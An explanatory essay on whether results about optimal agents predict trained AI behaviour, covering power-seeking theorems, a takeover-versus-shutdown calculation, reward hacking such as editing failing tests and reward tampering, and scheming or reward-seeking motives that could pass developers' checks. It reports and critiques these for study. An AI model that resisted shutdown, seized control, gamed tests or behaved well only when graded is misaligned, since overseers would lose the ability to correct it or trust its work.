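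Including the agent's code in the state doesn't help either. The code already determines the next action, or at least the probability of each action. But the maximum in the Bellman equation runs over every action in the MDP, including actions that this code would never produce in this state. The larger MDP can therefore describe what would be best for an agent free to take any action, even though its starting state contains a particular agent limited to the actions its code can produce.

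## What results about optimal agents say of trained ones

Forecasts about advanced AI often start from what would be best for an agent free to take any action. The reasoning is that training makes agents better at earning reward, so a very capable agent will behave much like an optimal policy. By this reasoning, a theorem about optimal policies in many environments also roughly describes what very capable agents will do.

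The best-known forecast of this kind is about power-seeking. It rests on the idea of instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents with very different goals would probably try to stay in operation and acquire resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into theorems about MDPs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

### Three end states against one

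Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go to a junction, from which it can go to A, B or C and stay there. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a reward for each state independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless run, so only the reward of the state where it ends up matters.

The optimal policy goes to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have it, so the junction is the better choice with probability 3/4. This holds whenever the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

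| Change to the example | Probability that the junction is best |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Shutdown always has a reward of 0.5 | 87.5% |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 62.5% |
| A, B and C always have the same reward as one another | 50% |
| Shutdown gets a bonus of 0.5 on top of its draw | 27% |
| Nine goals in ten rank shutdown first, and the rest are as before | 7.5% |

*(Rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 unless the row changes them.)*

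Discounting matters because the agent spends a step at the junction before it reaches A, B or C. With discount factor $\gamma$, it compares the shutdown reward with $(1-\gamma)$ times the junction's reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest reward among A, B and C. For uniform rewards, going to the junction is optimal with probability $1/2 + \gamma/4$.

### What the theorem covers

Turner and colleagues count permutations instead of choosing a distribution. They take any reward function and consider all the others that assign the same rewards to different states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the other three states has it in the remaining 18. When they write that "most" reward functions favor an action, they mean that at least as many permutations strictly favor it as strictly favor the alternative.

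Counting the reward permutations that favor an action doesn't give the probability that an agent will take it. If a designer gives shutdown a reward of 1 and the other three end states 0, three of the four ways to place that 1 favor the junction, but the optimal policy for the designer's reward function is certain to shut down.

The theorems apply to exactly optimal policies in finite MDPs where reward depends on the state. The main result about shutdown also assumes average reward. It compares two sets of long-run behaviors (a behavior might be staying in one state or cycling between several). If relabelling states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and neither set shares states with the agent's remaining options, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. A shutdown state allows only one long-run behavior, so optimal policies usually avoid it. A related result covers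 every discount factor but requires a stricter symmetry, which the junction example lacks because reaching A takes a step longer than shutting down.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of the best reward the agent can get from then on, rescaled to adjust for discounting. With uniformly distributed rewards, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the junction 3/4. However, seeking power is not always optimal, and they give an environment in which it is suboptimal for most reward functions.

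"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges several differences between its setting and real systems. Most real tasks are partially observable, and even superhuman policies are rarely optimal. Designers also try to choose good reward functions, so some permutations of a reward function are likelier than others. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

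### Decision rules that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't need optimality. The paper considers any procedure that takes settings, such as the reward function used in training, and returns a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if permuting the settings can switch its choice from the first set to the second. If $n$ permutations do this for all settings that lead to the first set, and never produce the same settings twice, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

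One example is the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost to the left will kill the player and the way to the right leads to a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death is best in two of them, so an optimal agent survives in the other four. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives more often than not. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always picks death, because that rule isn't retargetable.

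The prediction also depends on what the agent chooses between. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. If an agent chooses by rewards attached to the actions themselves, at least four times as many settings make it choose another action as make it choose "down". If "down" were the only way to stay alive, the same theorem would imply that the agent usually dies. To predict survival, we have to assume that the agent chooses between longer-term outcomes.

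The agent must also be able to reach those outcomes. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the game's first room, so changing the reward can't redirect it to another room. The Go-Explore algorithm explores much more thoroughly and probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since a useful training method has to work for many tasks.

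But a training method can produce agents for many different tasks without varying how they respond to shutdown. Suppose a developer trains every agent to stop on command, whatever its task. If this works, changing the task reward doesn't change how the agent responds to the command, so its response to shutdown is not retargetable in the relevant sense. We can't use the theorem to determine whether such training works.

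### Whether training draws goals at random

To turn a count of reward functions into a forecast, we have to assume something about which goals training produces. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) explicitly assumes that the agent's learned goal is a reward function, and that training is equally likely to produce any of the reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the data.

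They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, they swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly. The new goal fits the training data equally well but makes carrying on optimal. With $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the data avoid shutdown, ignoring ties. This lower bound is 3/4 for three states, as in the junction example, and 99 per cent for 99 states.

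The proof requires a high discount factor, non-negative rewards and a new situation from which the agent can't reach any state it saw in training. The shutdown state must also be new. If the training data include shutdowns, they constrain the reward for shutdown, and the swapped goal may no longer fit them. The result therefore doesn't cover agents that developers have trained to accept being switched off.

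Turner has since rejected forecasts based on this kind of counting. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, Turner (2024) describes his own two theorem papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He quotes another essay's example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. Roughly $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit those problems perfectly, and nearly all of them get most other sums wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, yet trained networks do generalise.

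This is strong evidence against a uniform draw over functions. It doesn't show that training favors goals compatible with shutdown, because the bias that helps networks add could push goals toward or away from compatibility with shutdown, depending on how training selects behavior.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different problem with counting. An agent maximizes its own values, not permutations of them, so it isn't clear why counting permutations should predict what it will do. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Under the theorem, entering Dreamland is now optimal for most permutations. If counting predicted behavior well, developers could therefore solve the shutdown problem just by adding harmless states.

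We can do the same to the junction example by letting the agent choose, as it shuts down, which of four idle screens to display while it is off. With independent rewards for all seven end states, the junction is now best with probability 3/7 instead of 3/4. If we assume that the agent values the four screens equally, the probability returns to 3/4, and if we assume that it also values A, B and C equally, the probability is 1/2. The result depends on which differences between states matter to the agent, which is already information about its goal.

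Thorstad also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will pursue. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that broad training makes extreme misgeneralisation less likely, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

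Part of the original idea also holds outside MDPs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees in which the agent has a utility for each final outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated utilities is more likely to choose the more powerful position. Survival gives more power than destruction if a surviving agent can always produce the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

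Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options, so in many situations we can't predict anything without knowing more about what the agent wants. Predictions are stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that power would let them bring about almost any distribution over outcomes.

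### A calculation about confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a paper from January, asks when an advanced AI would seize control from people. In the model, the AI earns a reward of 1 per step while it is running. At each step people shut it down with probability $p$, after which it earns nothing. It can instead take over at a one-time cost $C$, and then nobody can shut it down. Taking over at once is better than cooperating forever if $C$ is below

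$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, takeover is worth 99 before subtracting any losses from the takeover itself, and cooperation is worth 50.25. The AI would therefore give up as much as 48.75 steps of reward to remove a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step. Saklakov concludes that without strong alignment or institutional measures, a capable and far-sighted AI will choose confrontation by default.

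In the model, a takeover always succeeds. If an attempt can instead fail, and failure leads to permanent shutdown, we can multiply the takeover's value before costs by its chance of success.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Chance that takeover succeeds | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 100% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 100% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50% | None, even if free |
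| 0.9 | 1% | 100% | None, even if free |

The conclusion reverses if the AI's chance of success is only 50% or its discount factor is 0.9. Nobody knows what discount factor would describe a future AI, or whether any would. The calculation also treats the chance of shutdown as fixed, but it may depend on how the AI behaves.

Saklakov describes Turner and colleagues' theorem as showing that almost all reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. The theorem guarantees only that at least as many permutations of a reward function favor avoiding shutdown as favor shutdown, and in the junction example a quarter of goals favor shutdown. The thresholds in the table don't depend on the theorem, because the model sets the reward after shutdown to zero. The model represents an aligned AI by a very large $C$, so it can't be used to predict whether training will produce one.

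### Whether capable agents must maximise utility

Tarsney and Saklakov both assume that agents maximise expected utility. A common argument for this assumption is that others can exploit any agent that doesn't. Suppose an agent will pay a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, and another dollar to swap back. After two trades it has the same apple and two dollars less. According to the argument, capable AI will avoid such sure losses, any agent that avoids them maximises expected utility, and we can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do.

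The philosopher Adam Bales rejects all three premises in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, and Harris's *Summary* of the paper sets out the reasons.

Neither competition nor intelligence guarantees that a capable AI will avoid exploitation. Companies compete with one another, but their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce exploitable cyclic preferences. Animals tend to choose more consistently than people, even though people are more intelligent. Avoiding every possible sure loss is computationally intractable, and an agent gains nothing by guarding against trades that nobody will offer. An agent that did avoid every sure loss could still be exploited in other ways, such as by a trader who knows more about the stock market.

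An agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. It can violate continuity, as a strict priority on safety does, without ever accepting a sure loss. For example, it might give up a small benefit for even a tiny chance of a much better outcome. That may be unwise, but the agent isn't certain to lose, because the gamble could succeed. Tarsney is also sceptical of arguments from exploitation, despite using expected utility as a working assumption.

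We can predict what a utility maximiser will do only if we know something about its utility function, because any behaviour maximises a function that assigns 1 to the outcome the agent expects from that behaviour and 0 to everything else. We might infer the utility function from how developers train the agent, but then the prediction may depend entirely on our assumptions about training.

The objection to prediction is the most serious one for forecasting, because it would apply even to a perfectly consistent agent. The power-seeking theorems don't resolve it, since counting utility functions can't forecast behavior without an assumption about which ones agents will have. Bales accepts that AI systems may approximately avoid exploitation in situations where it is likely, such as dealings with people and other agents. That claim is much more modest, and researchers can check it by measuring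 how coherent a model's choices are.

### When learning has no end point

Abel and colleagues list, as one of their three dogmas, the idea that learning naturally ends when an agent finds an optimal policy. They observe that researchers tend to design agents that find a solution and then stop, such as a program that practices backgammon only until it plays well enough. They propose treating learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving and may never reach a solution. This raises the question of whether regret is still a useful measure when no optimal policy can be found.

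The big world hypothesis (Javed and Sutton, 2024) gives a reason to expect learning to continue. It holds that the world is much more complex than anything an agent inside it can represent. Even if the world's rules never change, they will appear to the agent to change. For example, a coding agent that can keep only one page of notes about a large repository may see a command succeed one day and fail the next, for a reason it had no room to record. As its work moves to other parts of the repository, it has to replace some of its notes.

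In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) argue that four standard practices do not suit agents that never stop learning.

| Standard practice | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| Model the environment as an MDP | Let the next observation depend on the whole history |
| Aim for a fixed policy or value function | Study how the agent behaves as it learns |
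| Evaluate by expected total reward | Evaluate by deviation regret |
| Test in episodes that restart | Test without resets or an obvious Markov state |

They argue that these practices support one another. If the aim is a fixed optimal policy, it makes sense to choose an environment that has one and to test the policy over repeated episodes. Estimating expected reward also requires repetition, because the agent has to try different actions from the same starting point. In a world that can't be reset, a high average reward may only mean that the agent happened to enter a good region early.

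Deviation regret evaluates an agent's choices in the situations it actually reaches. If an agent irreversibly deletes an important file on its first day, comparing it with an optimal policy would penalise it for that loss on every later day, even if it made the best of the situation. Deviation regret instead tests whether different choices would have been better in the situations that followed. Elelimy and colleagues report experiments in which current algorithms fail to learn continually and deviation regret detects the failure.

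They still assume that the agent's goal satisfies the five axioms of the reward hypothesis, so a designer can give up optimal policies and keep describing the goal as a reward.

### Whether one goal lasts through a long run

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, but its transcript grows, which can change its behavior. If a single fixed objective governs the agent, its choices should still serve that objective as the transcript grows.

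In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested how well agents keep to a goal in simulated stock trading. They gave the agent a portfolio to manage and, in its system prompt (the instructions at the start of the transcript), a goal of either maximising profits or minimising emissions. Each simulated quarter, the agent received new information and could buy and sell stocks. Some stocks served one goal and some the other, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's trades rather than from its own account of its goals.

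In one setting, the agent faced 30 quarters of pressure towards the competing goal. Stakeholders complained by email about the fund's direction and news articles praised its competitors, but no message directly told the agent to change its goal. In another setting, the prompt told the agent to pursue a different goal first, as a means to the main one, and then return to the main goal for ten quarters. The researchers also combined this switch with outside pressure.

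They measured what share of the available budget the agent invested in stocks that served its assigned goal. With $\phi_b$ for the share in a run without pressure or switching and $\phi_e$ for the share in the test run, the drift score is

$$\max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, for example, the score is 0.2. In tests where the agent had to switch goals, a separate score measured its failure to sell stocks it had bought for the temporary goal. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

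When the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, drift scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A model that treated the prompt as a fixed reward function would have predicted scores near zero. The method slightly overstates drift because it counts random changes towards the goal as zero, while changes away from the goal raise the average. This can't plausibly explain scores above 0.5.

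Results varied widely between models and prompts. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the most difficult setting, though every model drifted to some extent. Drift was associated with a tendency to match patterns in the transcript, which grew as the transcript got longer. All four models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current agents.

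An agent with a fixed objective could still respond to the emails. If its objective is to do what its employer wants, complaints from stakeholders are relevant evidence. A reward function for that broader objective might fit the results, but to predict anything with it, a researcher would have to write it down before the run and specify how much weight the emails should get.

### Predictions about imperfect agents

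A prediction about optimal agents can still be useful when an agent is slightly suboptimal. Suppose the agent in the junction example doesn't always choose the best end state, but its average reward per step is never more than 0.1 below the optimum. With uniform rewards, the junction is better than shutdown by more than 0.1 for 65 per cent of goals, and shutdown is better by more than 0.1 for 16 per cent. For the remaining goals, the agent could choose either. The probability that it goes to the junction is therefore between 65 and 84 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for an optimal agent. If its average reward could be as much as 0.5 below the optimum, the range is 27 to 98 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use.

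This calculation still assumes that goals come from independent draws. The figures of 3/4 and $n/(n+1)$ depend on a similar assumption even for optimal agents, and the confrontation threshold depends on a particular discount factor and chance of success. The prediction that an agent will keep one goal throughout a long run did not hold for the models that Arike and colleagues tested with a simple prompt.

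If an agent chooses actions for their effect on a task, and can finish the task only while it is running, it has a reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes, whatever the task is. The agent must be competent enough to notice that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, but it doesn't have to be optimal or have a randomly drawn goal. Whether it resists shutdown also depends on other influences on its choices, such as training to stop on command.

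An experimenter could test this with a coding agent that has access to its own shutdown script. The shutdown would come before the task is finished in some runs and afterwards in others. If the task drives resistance, the agent should interfere with the script more often when the shutdown comes early. Repeating both conditions with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown would measure how much the instruction reduces this interference.

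## What reward does to a network in training

Training an agent changes the weights of its neural network, the numbers that determine how probable each action is in each situation. In reinforcement learning, reward affects how the algorithm changes those weights. A network trained this way may or may not pursue reward.

### One update, step by step

Developers of language models mostly use policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO. The network samples several answers to a prompt, and a grader scores each one. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, often the average score, from each answer's score to get its advantage. It then changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

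Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If $R(y)$ is the reward and $b$ the baseline, expected reward $J$ rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the probability of answer $y$. The advantage, $R(y) - b$, multiplies this gradient, so a large positive advantage produces a large step in that direction and a negative advantage produces a step in the opposite direction. If the baseline $b$ is the average score, adding 100 points to every answer's score leaves the advantages, and therefore the update, unchanged.

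Suppose the coding agent with one failing test now gets a single attempt, with a reward of 1 if the test passes. It edits the test with probability 0.2 and otherwise tries to repair the bug, which works half of the time. Ten sampled answers might include two edits, four successful repairs and four failed ones. Six earn the reward, so the baseline is 0.6. For simplicity, assume the network has a single weight, the log-odds of editing. The gradient is then 0.8 for an edit and −0.2 for a repair.

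| Answer | Number | Advantage | Push on the log-odds of editing, per answer | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 2 | +0.4 | +0.32 | +0.64 |
| Successful repair | 4 | +0.4 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Failed repair | 4 | −0.6 | +0.12 | +0.48 |

The pushes add up to 0.80, or an average of 0.08 per answer. With a learning rate of 1, the log-odds of editing the test rise by 0.08, and the probability goes from 20 to 21.3 per cent. After about 14 such updates, the agent edits the test half the time.

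Here the training algorithm receives the reward and uses it to weight the update. The network never receives it, unlike the agent in the textbook loop, which receives a reward at every step. The example would work the same way for a network that had no concept of a grader.

0.08 is also the covariance between editing and reward in the sample. Other features of an answer that tend to occur with a high score can become more common in the same way, even if they didn't cause it. If the agent usually writes "the grader will accept this" before it edits a test, that sentence becomes more probable too.

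Whether and how fast the agent learns to edit the test depends on how often it does so at the start. If it starts by editing the test in 0.1 per cent of answers, the same algorithm needs about 2,000 updates to raise that to half, and an agent that never edits the test never learns to. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer". *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point to motives, because exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates.

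A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt also changes its answers to others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this. Without its noise term and one further factor, the change in the probability of answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$, after training on prompt $x'$, is

$$\Delta\pi(y_i \mid x) = \eta\,\pi(y_i \mid x)\sum_j \pi(y_j \mid x')\,K_{ij}\,A_j.$$

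Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_j$ is the advantage of answer $j$, and $K_{ij}$ measures how much an update on answer $j$ carries over to answer $i$. Rare answers gain slowly because of the factor $\pi(y_i \mid x)$.

Reward affects only $A_j$. The carry-over, $K_{ij}$, depends on how the network represents the two situations. Suppose the log-odds of editing tests in each of two repositories are the sum of a shared weight and a weight specific to that repository. If an update on the first repository raises the shared weight and that repository's own weight by 0.08 each, the log-odds rise by 0.16 there and by 0.08 in the second repository, where the agent hasn't attempted anything. The shared weight could stand for "edit tests that fail", "finish quickly" or "do what the grader accepts", and the reward in the first repository would be the same in each case.

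### Why reward need not become the goal

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner used this mechanism to argue that the way reinforcement learning works does not imply that very capable agents will be reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He also thought it unlikely that very capable agents would be like this, though he wrote that many people expected it.

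Turner's main example is an agent that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a button whenever it does so. The computations active at the time concern rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens those computations. Later the agent works out that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, when nothing in its training has strengthened thoughts about the button. An agent that wants the rubbish cleared away may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because it can foresee that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to clear away less.

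Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner gives two reasons why it need not produce agents that want reward. First, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly care about other things. Second, training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training can't favor wanting the reward over wanting to reach the object.

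The first reply shows that the inference is invalid, though its conclusion could still be true. The second depends on the word "always". When the grader makes mistakes, such as when a faulty test rejects correct code, an agent that wants to please the grader can score higher than one that wants to do the task, and training then distinguishes between them.

Turner accepts that some algorithms, such as value iteration, provably find a policy that maximises reward. But the proofs require the algorithm to take account of every state and action, including any that involve tampering with the reward. He compares this to a learning rule that would force a person to cross the world to take a very rewarding drug. He considers these theorems irrelevant to practical training, because an agent that tried every action in the real world at least once would soon destroy itself.

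Turner also argues that designers should treat a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement, though they often write it as if it expressed how good each outcome is. On this view, a bonus for progress makes sense even if progress has no value in itself, because the bonus is meant to strengthen a useful habit. It also means that designers should ask which computations a reward will strengthen, regardless of whether the reward function would be safe to maximise.

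### What Turner has changed

By 2025, language models were often hard-coding the answers to unit tests, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his essay. He answers that "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming and reward optimisation, where the agent tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. His essay was about reward optimisation, and he thinks the behavior people have observed is almost purely specification gaming.

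Turner cites evidence about tampering from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, which he takes as support for his prediction. But the result concerns an old model and one kind of behavior, and a model can care about its score without tampering. Even at that rate, a million such opportunities would produce about 240 cases.

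In 2022 Turner argued that reward-seeking would have to emerge early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent knows nothing about reward at that stage. He has since withdrawn this argument, because a language model has read about reward, graders and misbehaving AI before its reinforcement learning starts. The algorithm can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the first update. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did. He adds that models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs pursue reward, and that a developer could probably get a language model to prioritise reward just by telling it to.

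He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser, and he has stated what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without the completed task over the completed task without the higher signal, more than 70 per cent of the time and in varied contexts.
- The behavior comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from an instruction to maximise reward or from finetuning on examples of doing so.
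- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, such as by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

A second prediction is about systems that become reward optimisers "spontaneously". To refute it, researchers would also have to show that the behavior doesn't come from imitating stories about AI, for example by reproducing the behavior in a model that had never read about AI.

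The third condition makes Turner's test strict, because a model could think about its grader in every task and still pass as harmless as long as it never touched or deceived the grading process. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses a broader definition, under which a model is reward-seeking if it actively reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the conclusion. He uses four cases to distinguish reward-seeking from specification gaming.

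| | Games the specification | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons about reward** | Hard-codes the tests because that will score higher | Considers hard-coding the tests, but expects a grader to catch it |
| **Does not** | A boat in a video game spins in circles to collect points | Solves the coding task without thinking about the score |

Meinke writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. That claim is compatible with Turner's prediction, because such models might never prefer the reward signal to the task in the way his test requires. But it conflicts with the 2022 essay, in which thoughts about reward play a minor part. Meinke worries most about the top right case, where the agent behaves well while it expects competent grading and may stop when it expects none.

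He cites as an example of such generalisation an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a high score. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that act, so the models must have generalised from a broader pursuit of reward. A general habit of getting answers by any available route might also explain it. Turner similarly argues that "To get higher reward, I should do X" in a model's written reasoning could express a final goal, a means to some other goal, a phrase copied from stories about AI or a loose way of saying "to do this well". Telling these apart requires experiments that separate reward from the task, such as those in which researchers taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their graders and users wanted different things.

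### Agents that plan

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which strengthen or weaken behavior without using a model of the world to predict its results. Critics reply that the advanced agents people worry about will plan. If an agent is built to predict the reward of each plan and choose the plan with the highest, reward is its target. On this view, the essay describes habits, and a more rational agent would optimize reward more strictly.

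The reply is right about such an agent's decision rule, but the agent maximises predicted reward, so its choices also depend on how it learned to predict. Suppose the sorting robot that could tape a picture of a well-sorted shelf over its camera now plans with a predictor trained only on runs in which the camera was uncovered. In those runs, reward matched both the images and the shelf. A predictor that learned to go by the images will predict high reward for covering the camera, whereas one that learned to go by the shelf will predict zero. Both fit the training data perfectly, so the question of how the agent will generalise remains open, though it now concerns the predictor rather than the policy.

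Both sides use people as an example. People plan, and most say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a life of perfect experiences, which suggests that they value the things that used to bring them reward. The critics answer that people do optimise reward, but badly, because when they imagine the choice they picture so vividly the grief of those they would leave behind. Turner himself suspects that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure.

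Current language models fall between the two cases. Developers train them with policy gradients, but the models can plan in their written reasoning. Training also shapes what they plan for.

### Several motives that fit equally well

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, December 2025) gives a more general account. It starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations in the network that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. A motive is a pattern that favors actions expected to lead to some result. This describes only the network's behavior, without implying that the network contains separate parts.

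To predict which patterns will spread, researchers can draw a causal graph of what the agent's actions can bring about. In one example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, and a higher reward gives the pattern that earned it more influence over the deployed agent. Researchers can then place each candidate motive on the graph and ask whether pursuing it would increase that influence.

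The same motive can spread or die out in training depending on what the agent can do. For example, an agent might want a high number in its log files. If it can edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, it will do that, and training won't strengthen the motive. If it can't edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests, and training then strengthens the motive even though the log file has no effect on training.

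On Mallen and Shlegeris's example graph, which leaves out important mechanisms, three kinds of motive fit training as well as any motive can. The first, which they call fitness-seeking, is wanting influence after deployment or something that directly causes it, such as reward. The second is scheming, where the agent has a long-term goal that it can serve only if training leaves it with influence. The third is a patchwork of narrower motives, each of which earns reward in its own context. As an example, they mention an Anthropic model that gamed specifications when coding and behaved well in chat. On a more realistic graph, some of these motives might fit less well. Reward-seekers could fail checks that developers run outside training, and schemers might give up influence when they see a better way to serve their goal.

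A hypothetical case shows why the training score can't distinguish the three. Of 100 training tasks, 95 have correct tests and 5 have faulty tests that only hard-coded answers will pass. After training, the developers credibly offer the agent a high reward for sabotaging a program, to see whether it accepts.

| What the agent wants | Training tasks passed | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does what the user intended | 95 | Declines |
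| Passing tests, by any route | 100 | Declines, if sabotage passes no tests |
| Reward | 100 | Accepts |
| Influence after deployment | 100 | Declines, so that developers will deploy it |

Of the four motives, training works against only the intended one. The offer exposes the reward-seeker, but an agent that wants influence responds to it the same way as an agent with the intended motive. So developers who keep retraining until an agent passes their checks may get either the intended motive or one that makes the agent good at passing checks.

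Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that fit training equally well. It also says it is far from certain that any of them will emerge.

A motive doesn't have to fit the training score perfectly, either. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which the training score updates a prior. Current models remain close to what they learned in pretraining, and many probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the tricks that would have raised their scores. Other priors favor different motives. A general motive may be simpler to represent than a long list of special ones, which favors reward-seeking and scheming over a patchwork. A prior for speed favors the patchwork, because an agent with a habit for each context needs less reasoning. There are more possible long-term goals than ways to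 want reward, which seems to favor scheming, but like other counting arguments, this one depends on how one divides up the goals.

The breadth of training also matters. An agent with a patchwork of special motives has none that fits a new environment. If it knows how to get a high score there, updates will strengthen whichever general motive uses that knowledge. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, and then one special motive for each would be enough.

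The model rules out very little without some view of the priors. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that it can represent any behavior by giving the agent a separate motive for each context. An update could also change what the agent believes instead of what it wants. An agent that gets a low score for refusing to hard-code an answer might come to believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. Unlike a reward-seeker, it would stop hard-coding answers if the developers convinced it that they didn't want them.

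They list other limits. Chance events early in training may have lasting effects. If a grader catches and penalises a trick the first few times, the agent may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. The most important omission is reflection. A system that reasons at length about its own goals, or whose copies pass notes to each other, may arrive at preferences that have little to do with what training rewarded. Mallen has since said that reflection may be the main cause of AI motivations, and that he should have made the omission clearer.

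### The coin and the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in the early 2020s. They trained agents on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

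The reward function had always given reward for getting the coin, so someone who assumed that the agents were maximising that function would have predicted the wrong behavior. The agents weren't optimising reward in Turner's sense either, since running to the end of the level no longer brought any reward.

Researchers have since tried to forecast an agent's behavior in unfamiliar situations from its training pipeline. A May 2026 project covered more than 100 training pipelines and 250 test environments and produced a prediction method that fits the observed behavior well. The hardest test for any such method is predicting the behavior of agents trained with a pipeline that wasn't used to fit it.

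### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns one part of the behavioral selection model into mathematics. It sorts an agent's runs into those with reward-seeking reasoning and those without, and asks which kind takes over. Its equations resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(s_R - s_L),$$

where $p$ is the share of runs with reward-seeking reasoning, $s_R$ is the average reward of those runs and $s_L$ is that of the others. The log-odds of reward-seeking rise at the rate $s_R - s_L$, which the post calls the skill gap.

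The post also assumes that the agent gets better at both approaches with practice, at rates called learnabilities, and that both can eventually reach a perfect score. If the direct approach catches up quickly, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it has spread. The post further assumes that what the agent learns in one environment transfers to similar ones.

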